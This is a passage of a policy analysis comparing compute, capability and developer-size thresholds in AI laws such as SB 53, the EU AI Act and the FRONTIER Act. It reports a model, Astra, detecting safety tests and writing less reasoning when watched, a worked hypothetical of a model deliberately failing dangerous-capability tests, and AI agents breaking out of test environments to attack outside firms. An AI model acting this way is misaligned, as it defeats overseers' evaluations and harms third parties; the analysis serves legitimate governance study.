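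Tools and information also add capability. Hooker cites an estimate that some techniques outside training bring gains of 5 to 20 times. A user can give a model whole books to read along with a question, or connect it to a search engine, with little or no additional training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to tools.

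In September 2026, Ansari compared the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary approach and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. The American state acts, which his comparison leaves out, also use training compute alone to decide which models are covered. The gap is in how these laws select models. Once a model is covered, some duties do apply to its use, such as the developer's duty to report serious incidents.

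Inference compute is hard to add to the total because the amount depends on the user. The same model may spend a second on one person's question and a day on another's. A developer could report a maximum setting, but that would not account for customers who run the model many times and pick the best answer.

Ansari would regulate the service instead of the model. A law could require providers to record how much compute each request uses, verify their customers' identities, license access to particular models, and limit how fast a customer can send requests. The main commercial providers already do much of this to bill customers and prevent abuse. They report the number of tokens in each answer, and several list reasoning tokens separately.

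Ansari assessed 20 such measures and rated 15 as having a commercial technical basis today. A second reviewer checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. The measures work best against ordinary customers of a cooperative company, and Ansari finds none adequate against a state that runs the models itself. They also miss a person who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Recording individual requests, which he compares to the surveillance of communications, raises privacy problems that counting training compute does not.

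### Splitting a run across data centres

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball considers training one model in several places at once. This does not reduce the compute counted under California or EU law, since both count the model's training wherever it takes place, but it can make the total harder for officials to see.

His main example is a rule that makes data centres verify the identity of large customers. SB 1047 would have required this when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. If each data centre checks only its own customers, a developer can divide the run among three or four of them and stay below the limit at each. To prevent this, a rule would have to count a customer's total use across companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that billing records do not show this total, because each provider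 sees only its own. Software that recognises AI training from patterns such as power use reached 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud centres, but it becomes less accurate when a run spans several providers.

Ball is not very worried that the leading American companies will hide their runs. He calls decentralised training a "nontrivial technical challenge" because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to billions of parameters, and distance slows the exchange. A developer that wanted no single provider to see the whole run would have to split it across data centres with different owners, and Ball leaves open whether that would work.

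### What the legal texts count

Legislators have dealt with some of these techniques. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, this applied only when the original model was already above 10^26 operations. A developer could have started with a model trained on 9 × 10^25 operations and kept fine-tuning it without being covered. SB 53 removes that gap by adding the developer's later training to the first run, whatever the size of the first run.

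The California act leaves another gap when two companies share the training of a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second adds 4 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used that much, and on a natural reading of the act neither is a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the second company can acquire duties of its own, because it has used half as much compute as the original training and the guidelines permit only a third. That one-third limit is still more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos recommend.

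It is unclear whether the one-third rule covers distillation, because a student model trained from scratch is new rather than modified. The EU partly addresses this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If training a student takes 9 × 10^24 operations and its teacher uses another 2 × 10^24 to write the training text, the total passes the 10^25 threshold. The recital that explains the count does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

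New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025, also treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one and had spent more than $5 million on the compute. The cost condition spared hobbyists and small research groups. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24, so the distillation clause covered models made with far less compute than the main threshold. The 2026 amendments removed the clause, adopting California's definition and making no mention of distillation.

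A developer may also be able to change which category a model belongs to. Executive Order 14110, for example, set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker points out that a developer could keep such data below half of the total and face the general threshold instead. Galactica, a scientific language model, could work with biological sequences without having been trained mainly on them.

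Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. She would also combine compute with measures of performance in a risk index. A percentile of training compute alone would miss capability gained through distillation and inference, just as a fixed number does, so the performance measures would have to detect it.

### Whether the law is the cause

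The compute savings show that a developer could stay under a threshold and lose little capability, but not that any developer has done so because of the law. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that a compute threshold encourages providers to optimise their models to fall below it. Her claim is a prediction about incentives, and developers had strong reasons apart from the law to use most of these methods.

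Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the distillation of neural networks in 2015, eight years before Executive Order 14110. Developers distil models because small ones answer faster and cost less to run. Meta trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 with the help of a larger model called Behemoth. Companies use reasoning training because it improves a model more than the same compute spent on ordinary training. They want to spread runs over several sites partly because a local electricity grid may not be able to supply ten gigawatts, while five grids could supply two each. Ball notes that American export controls give developers in China a further reason to economise on compute. Those controls do influence how developers train, but they restrict chips rather than set a threshold for models.

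A developer's motive doesn't matter when counting the capable models a threshold misses, because a model distilled to save electricity is missed just like one distilled to avoid paperwork. Motive does matter when drafting the rule. A clause that applied only to deliberate avoidance would rarely succeed, since a developer could almost always show that its design was cheaper. Rules that depend on measurable facts, such as the Commission's one-third and New York's $5 million thresholds, avoid that argument.

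Whether developers changed their designs because of the law also affects how much harm the law does. If they would have chosen the same designs anyway, the threshold loses coverage but does not distort their work. If they give up better designs to stay below the threshold, society also loses the benefit of those designs. To demonstrate this distortion, a researcher would need to find developers keeping models just under a threshold after it was announced, in a way that prices and engineering cannot explain.

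## The case for capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what the finished model can do, so developers can't avoid it through distillation, reuse of old models or long inference. These methods can keep a model under a compute threshold because the law counts the operations that went into training. If two models can give a novice the same help in making a nerve agent, both fall on the same side of a capability threshold, even if one took a hundred times as much compute to train.

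*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces the risks of advanced models to their capabilities, many of which people can use for good or ill. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them. A capability threshold relies on only the last of the three imperfect links between compute and risk, the one from capability to risk.

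### Working back from an acceptable risk

A legislature could also set a threshold for risk itself, such as a maximum yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, but suggest that a risk threshold can help in choosing the capability threshold.

A company could derive a capability threshold from the level of risk it accepts. Suppose, using invented figures, that it accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model enables a biological attack, and expects five groups a year to try. Each group's chance of success must then stay below about 1 in 5,000. If an attack takes four equally hard, independent steps, a group reaches that level when it succeeds at each step about 12% of the time, because 0.12^4 is roughly 1/5,000. The company could ask untrained volunteers to attempt harmless versions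 of the steps with the model's help, and add safeguards once they succeed more than 12% of the time.

If 50 groups try each year instead of five, the capability threshold falls from 12% to about 7%, so a tenfold error in the number of groups changes it by less than half. The assumption that the steps are independent may matter more. A group that completes one step is probably better than average at the next, which would make 12% too lenient.

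Companies adopted capability thresholds before legislatures did. By mid-2024, three frontier developers had published policies that named dangerous capabilities and described when to add safeguards before a model reached them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. But a company that writes its own policy can also loosen it. Rodriguez adds that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

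### Capability in legal texts

Lawmakers have written capability into law several times, nearly always by describing it in words instead of setting a test score. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Executive Order 14110 defined the models it covered in two ways. One was a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, for use until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. The main definition covered large general-purpose models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. One such task was making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model still met this definition if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability.

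California came close to enacting a measurable capability threshold. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024 on common benchmarks. The drafters wanted to catch later models that reached the same performance with less compute. After protests that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly removed the benchmark clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

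Replacing the capability clause with a cost condition reversed the effect of the second test. The May text covered models that met either the compute test or the capability test, so the capability clause widened coverage. The final text required a model to meet both the compute and cost conditions, so the cost condition could only narrow it. A later model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations that matched the 2024 standard would have been covered by the May text, but not by the final text unless the state agency that was to set the compute figure from 2027 had lowered it. However, to apply the May clause, a developer would have needed to know how a 10^26 model from 2024 scored, and on which tests.

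The EU AI Act contains the most developed capability test now in force. A provider or official can assess "high impact capabilities" with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In doing so, it considers seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include test results as well as inputs such as parameter count and training data, so its decision does not rest on a single score.

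Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the capability test, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. If the Commission designates a model, the provider can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons, according to the text of the article reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

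It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model below 10^25. The Commission first formally used its powers over general-purpose models on 29 August 2026, when it sent requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

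Two days later the Commission did designate ChatGPT, but under the Digital Services Act. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) explains that this law puts stricter duties on search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function. The Commission still had to decide that a chatbot counts as a search engine, but the size of the service was not in dispute. To designate a model below 10^25 under the AI Act, the Commission would have to show what the model can do or how far its impact reaches, and the provider could later challenge the finding.

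The Commission has few people for this work. In July 2026 its model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

The American states let developers set their own capability thresholds. Committee amendments added such thresholds to California's SB 53 in July 2025, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The amendments required developers to include thresholds in their safety protocols and to disclose when a model exceeded one and what they did about it. The enacted law keeps the central idea but does not say how high the thresholds should be, so one company could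 call a model dangerous when it helps a biology student, and another only when it helps someone with no training.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this arrangement as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on the companies' expertise to design safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can check. To produce a common standard, officials would have to compare the companies' thresholds and eventually set a minimum, which SB 53 does not give them the power to do.

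### Why a fixed test score is hard to enact

The EU's AI Office concluded that it could not precisely list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. It instead defined these models by their training compute and the kinds of output they can produce. A score for dangerous capability would be even harder to define.

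Tests saturate, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that December, and the score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 50% with GPT-4o to 95% with o1-high. A law drafted that summer with a 90% threshold would have looked demanding, but it would have covered the best model by the end of the year. After that, regulators could not have used the test to tell whether the next model was slightly better or far more dangerous.

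Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) that AI capabilities were doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. At those rates, capabilities would grow about sixfold in software development and twelvefold in cybersecurity in that time.

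Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. More inference compute can raise a model's score, so a statute would have to fix the testing budget as well as the score. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts, each independent of the others, and the legal threshold is 50%. The model is far below the threshold with one attempt, but with 14 the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%, which puts it above. A criminal can keep trying, which is an argument for a generous budget. But a test budget based on a criminal with a few hundred dollars would reveal little about what a state with thousands of chips could do with the model.

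Better tools or a little more training can also raise a model's score. The phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit" in Executive Order 14110 addressed this in principle, but left officials and developers to argue about what counts as easy.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. According to Rodriguez, Astra could tell in about half of its safety tests. When the testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought (the log of its reasoning), it wrote much less there. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez is arguing for slower AI development and reports these results second-hand.

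A model that recognises a test changes the result for a capability threshold only if it also underperforms, but the effect could be large. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately fails half of those because it recognises them as tests. It would score 40%, and a law with a threshold of 60% would not cover it. Testers can make deliberate failure harder by training the model on similar tasks, so that it gets used to showing what it can do, but they cannot be sure that they have reached its limit. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can fail for many reasons but rarely solves a hard task by accident.

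A developer whose duties depend on test scores also has a reason to test less thoroughly or to withhold high scores. Independent testers reduce that problem but don't remove it. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

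This is why lawmakers describe capabilities in words. An official can use new tests to judge whether a model meets a verbal standard as old tests stop being useful, and can take account of how the tests were run. The drawback is that developers can't know in advance how the official will judge. The Institute for Law and AI proposes that the legislature enact a general description, which has democratic authority and rarely needs changing, and that an agency issue and update the detailed criteria.

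### Finding out too late

Critics object that capability thresholds are circular. Somebody has to test a model to know whether the law applies to it, and the developer has to train the model before anyone can test it. By then, thieves could have stolen the model or the developer could have used it internally, so the law's safeguards for dangerous models would start to protect the public only after the danger existed.

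The usual reply is to use compute to select which models to test, so that developers know before training that testing will follow. This determines who must pay for tests and when, but not what protection the model needs during training, because there are no test results yet.

Developers can narrow that gap by testing unfinished models. Suppose a company tests its model each time the training compute doubles and finds that the success rate on a dangerous task goes from 2% to 4% to 8%. If the threshold is 12%, the company should expect the model to pass it by the next doubling, and can tighten security before then. The method fails if the ability appears suddenly between two tests. A company worried about that could test more often or set an early warning at 6%, though it would sometimes pay for security it doesn't need.

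Article 52 rests on the same idea when it requires providers to give notice once they learn that a model will meet the test, as did SB 1047's clause on what one "could reasonably" expect. Both rely on forecasts of capability, which, like compute counts, are better suited to triggering light duties than a ban.

Compute thresholds miss models that fall below them, such as distilled ones. In the EU, an alert from the scientific panel could still lead to such a model's designation, though probably only after people have begun to use it and the experts have seen what it can do. The American state acts have no similar procedure.

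### Limiting an activity

Some dangers arise while a company is still building a model. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for stronger rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out the resulting proposals on 18 November.

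The state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to each company, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. In an emergency, it could order a model to be shut down immediately. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most serious incidents, and would have to report any loss of control whether or not it hurt anyone.

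The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Wiblin, who argues for the plan in the podcast *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could limit that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

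Such a cap would limit an activity, regardless of how much compute a particular model took to train or how it scored on a test. A company at its limit could still release models, serve customers and let human researchers run experiments. Inference compute that AI agents use for research would count toward the limit, though the training thresholds leave it out.

Limiting the share of compute that companies give to AI-directed experiments would require someone to measure it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds no systematic reporting on that share, or on how much of their AI research companies have automated. Automated research also has no obvious starting point. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball expects automation to arrive gradually and mostly out of public view. A rule that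 applied only to fully automated research would miss everything before that stage, whereas a limit on compute share can apply to partial automation.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to measure a related quantity, the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. The company would log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours, the user, the code and data, and the AI agent, if any, that started it. It would convert different chips into a common unit, and people and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers.

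Their category is wider than California's, because it includes experiments that humans plan and start. The record of which agent started each job would help an auditor tell these experiments from the ones AI agents start, but it would not settle every case, such as when a researcher approves 200 AI-designed experiments an hour. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't get around the limit by relabelling their work. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. They count any project that improves capabilities, even if it also serves safety.

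Under this proposal, each company would publish descriptions of, for example, 30 projects from those it classes as unrelated to capabilities, so that readers could spot relabelling. The projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be selected. If a company had mislabelled 10% of this compute, the chance that at least one of the 30 was mislabelled would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. Readers would also have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

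Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would face great pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports a share of 20% could really be at 26%. That error would matter little for a cap meant to stop a company from giving most of its chips to automated research, but it would make a 5% cap almost unenforceable.

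A cap on the share of chips used for AI research also lets that research grow with the company. Under a 10% cap, a developer with a million chips could give 100,000 to AI researchers, and if it expanded to three million, it could give them 300,000. The developer could also buy more chips for customer service to raise the number it may use for research. A limit on the absolute number would prevent this, though it would restrict the largest companies most and would need revising as chips and research agents improve.

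The state would still need grounds for imposing the cap. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose specifying in advance when automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and then giving companies incentives to shift resources to safer work. In comments on a proposal for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) writes that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. Until they do, officials could see from the quarterly reports how much compute goes to automated research, but would have to judge for themselves when the amount becomes dangerous.

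None of this is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December. Wiblin notes that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, welcomed other parts of the plan but did not mention the cap. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. The legislature could act faster with a two-thirds majority or in a special session.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a mandatory waiting period instead of a limit on compute. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay, reports that when a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. An inspector can check a date more easily than a share of compute, but deciding which models advance the frontier requires a capability test.

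## The case for regulating large developers instead of models

A limit on how much computing a company gives to automated research applies to the company, regardless of which models it trains. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI law as a whole should regulate companies in this way. The law would first identify large AI developers, based on factors such as their research spending. Their duties would then mostly concern how they behave, and only partly the properties of particular models.

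Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Ball, who doubted that SB 1047 would have covered o1-mini, wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office. *Trust but Verify*, on which he advised, lists OpenAI as his current employer. Ramakrishnan and Ball call their ideas exploratory and take no position on how strict the duties should be.

### Dangers outside any single model

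A developer might guard a new training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. The developer might also hire a saboteur without proper checks, or quietly abolish its internal safeguards against such failures. Rules about how the developer tests and releases its models would not cover any of this.

Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Working together, the two could create serious risks that neither poses alone. A hundred small models that divide up a task raise the same difficulty, because each may have been trained with too little compute to cross a threshold.

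Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does, and US law regulates medicines product by product. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its procedures, so many financial rules depend on facts about the institution, such as its size. Like a bank, an AI company has to keep monitoring its product, since attackers keep finding ways around its safeguards or hide instructions in web pages that an AI agent will read.

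This comparison works best for models that people use through the developer's own servers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is more like the medicine, because the developer's conduct after release has little effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

A developer trigger also lets lawmakers avoid some hard questions about counting compute. With a compute threshold, they have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and the company restarts it from an earlier point, and whether all customer use counts as training if the model keeps learning during that use. A model above the threshold might also discover a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, so the same model could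 be covered in one state but not in another.

Deciding what counts as a new model is also hard, since companies constantly adjust and combine old ones. A developer-based law could avoid the question by having each company report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found in any of its models, and separately on big decisions it makes between those reports.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are equally wary of relying mainly on rules about how AI is used. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required businesses to produce impact assessments if they used AI in decisions that materially affect people's access to jobs or to services such as loans. The bill's wording was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also have little ability to detect a tendency to deceive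 that a model acquired in training.

Rules based on a developer's size are also harder to evade. A developer can use distillation or longer inference to keep a model under a compute threshold with little loss of capability, but it has fewer ways to reduce its own size. If frontier work costs billions of dollars a year, a company that cuts its research budget below $1 billion to escape the rules probably can't stay at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and expect their finances to change far more slowly than their models.

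### How a developer trigger works

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the law can apply before the money has produced a model. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they say a legislature could count only spending on compute.

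A spending threshold still needs a definition of spending. Suppose a laboratory buys $3 billion of chips that it expects to use for five years, and spends $300 million a year on everything else. If it spreads the cost of the chips evenly over the five years in its accounts, its annual spending comes to $900 million, of which $600 million is for chips. The laboratory would appear to fall below the threshold, although it paid $3.3 billion in the first year.

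The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, counts AI development spending regardless of how the company accounts for it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes the bill's three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also need a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration. A licensed outside body must continuously assess those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, a tier that about five companies reach.

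Ball and Ramakrishnan accept combining model-based and company-based tests as a sensible intermediate step. A law could apply to any company that develops a sufficiently large model, then regulate that company's conduct as a whole. SB 53 already uses both kinds of test.

Anthropic (2026) proposes a mixture of its own in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. A developer is covered if it meets this condition:

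a model above 10^25 FLOP **and** (AI revenue above $500 million a year **or** AI research spending above $1 billion a year)

Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested thresholds of about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. California's legislature also raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while drafting SB 53, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

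Anthropic's revenue test is narrower than California's, which counts all of a company's gross revenue. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales that trained a very large model would be a large developer in California. Under Anthropic's rule, it would qualify only if it had $500 million in revenue from AI or spent $1 billion on AI research. That seems fairer to the supermarket, but someone would have to decide, for instance, how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI.

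A covered company would have to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders, and on any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. This would reduce the advantage of distillation. If the company sells a small model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the compute threshold, the report would still have to cover it.

Anthropic has since shown members of Congress a draft federal bill, which would also let a judge block a model in narrow circumstances. A spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the size condition to the framework but does not mention it when describing the bill, so the bill's coverage rule may differ. Supporters of developer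 triggers may still dislike the rest of the draft. Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

### Would it reach start-ups?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, asked in October whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

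He is right about the figure of 10^25 operations. A handful of models have now used more than ten times that much compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the compute for a final training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, which many start-ups could raise.

If the bill keeps the framework's size condition, however, the start-ups he has in mind are exempt for now. A company with $30 million in AI revenue and an $80 million research budget could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or even 2 × 10^26, without being covered. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue that triples its sales every year would pass $500 million in just over two years. At 50% growth, it would take nearly six. Either way, its AI revenue would have grown tenfold, and few people would still call it small. Research spending could bring a start-up under the law sooner, but only if investors fund more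 than $1 billion of it a year.

The objection is stronger for established software companies. One with $600 million in AI revenue might spend $7 million, just over 1% of that, to train a model for its own products. It would meet both conditions despite being far from the frontier, and would need the same outside evaluations as the leading laboratories. As computing gets cheaper, the compute condition will exclude fewer of these companies, until the size condition almost entirely determines which ones are covered.

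The size condition also weakens over time. The framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation but includes no such adjustment for the $1 billion. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys now. Neither figure grows with the AI industry. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Congress could also exempt the software company in the example by starting from 10^26, as the FRONTIER Act does.

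### Four developers

The choice of trigger matters most for developers that are large in one respect and small in another. Of the four invented developers below, the first is an established commercial laboratory. The second has raised $3 billion and spends it evenly over four years without selling anything. The third receives free chips from a foreign government. The fourth, founded by former employees of a large AI company, lets anyone download its model. The combined rule is the one in Anthropic's framework.

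| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | AI revenue per year | AI research spending per year | Compute above 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | $6 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up without revenue | 1.5 × 10^26 | None | $750 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| State-backed foreign laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $400 million, plus chips worth $900 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if the free chips count |
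| Open-weight spin-out | 4 × 10^25 | $20 million | $90 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless the law counts it with its former parent |

The compute threshold covers all four, while the revenue threshold covers only one. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the combined rule can never cover more developers than the compute condition alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example threshold of $1 billion in research spending would also miss the start-up.

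*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* discusses a real company like the start-up in the table, Safe Superintelligence, which is led by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and has more than $3 billion in funding. Under the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the company could have trained a model above 10^26 operations without telling anyone, because the draft's duties depended on revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the basic duties begin on the day a developer crosses the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. The start-up in the table would owe those duties, but with no revenue it would stay out of the heavier tiers.

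California's tiers work similarly. The first three developers would all have the lighter duties, but only the rich laboratory would have the full set. The spin-out would have none, because its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

A foreign laboratory's location does not exempt it from the state acts, but an American official would struggle to find out how many chips a foreign government had supplied or what they were worth. A compute threshold also depends on the laboratory's own figures. Testers could use a released model's performance to judge whether those figures are plausible, but they could learn little from it about who paid for the chips.

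### Affiliates, late revenue and small developers

A company that spends $1.8 billion on research could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting the work between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other fields of law already deal with this problem. Banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control, and US labour law can treat several companies as a single enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such a split to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

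SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. The Great American AI Act draft did the same, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The scope provisions in Anthropic's framework do not mention affiliates. Even a good affiliate rule is limited because it depends on control. If a spin-out's former parent keeps 30% of the shares and supplies all the chips, officials have to decide whether that amounts to control. If the parent has sold its shares, the spin-out is a separate company, even if its founders gained much of their expertise at the parent.

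Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that California's early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The statute already sets the two figures, so much of what is left to decide involves questions about control like these.

Developers also earn revenue from a model only after training it, and SB 53 counts only the previous calendar year's revenue. Suppose a start-up finishes training a model above 10^26 operations at the end of March 2027 and earns $900 million from it by December. The start-up has only the lighter duties until it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, nine months after the model could first have been stolen or misused. A company that never sells access to its model, and uses it to trade on financial markets, might have no AI revenue, depending on how the law treats trading profits. Research spending is a better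 measure here because the company has to spend the money before the model exists.

Size conditions do not cover a small developer with a dangerous model. If a $5 million project could produce a model that helps people build biological weapons, it would be exempt under all the revenue and spending thresholds discussed here. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly addresses this gap. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider covering any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, but they urge caution while experts disagree about what would prove that a model has them.

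They admit that they have no very good answer if many small developers can build such models. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without international cooperation. They would instead spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of the most advanced models. They think the companies that build those models would still need rules of their own.

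## How the reach of a fixed number changes over time

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, because the largest companies use more and more compute to train their best models. But better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a training run below the threshold can produce a model that once required a run above it. This makes the problem of small developers with dangerous models worse each year.

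These two kinds of drift don't cancel out, so after a few years the law may cover dozens of models that have become ordinary and still miss a new one with the ability that worried the legislature.

### Two sums

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year, 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. By then a developer could match today's model without crossing either the American or the European threshold.

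Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continues for three years, the largest run will use 125 times (5 × 5 × 5) as much compute as today's largest. Epoch AI gives a range of four to six times a year, which would make the three-year multiple between 64 and 216.

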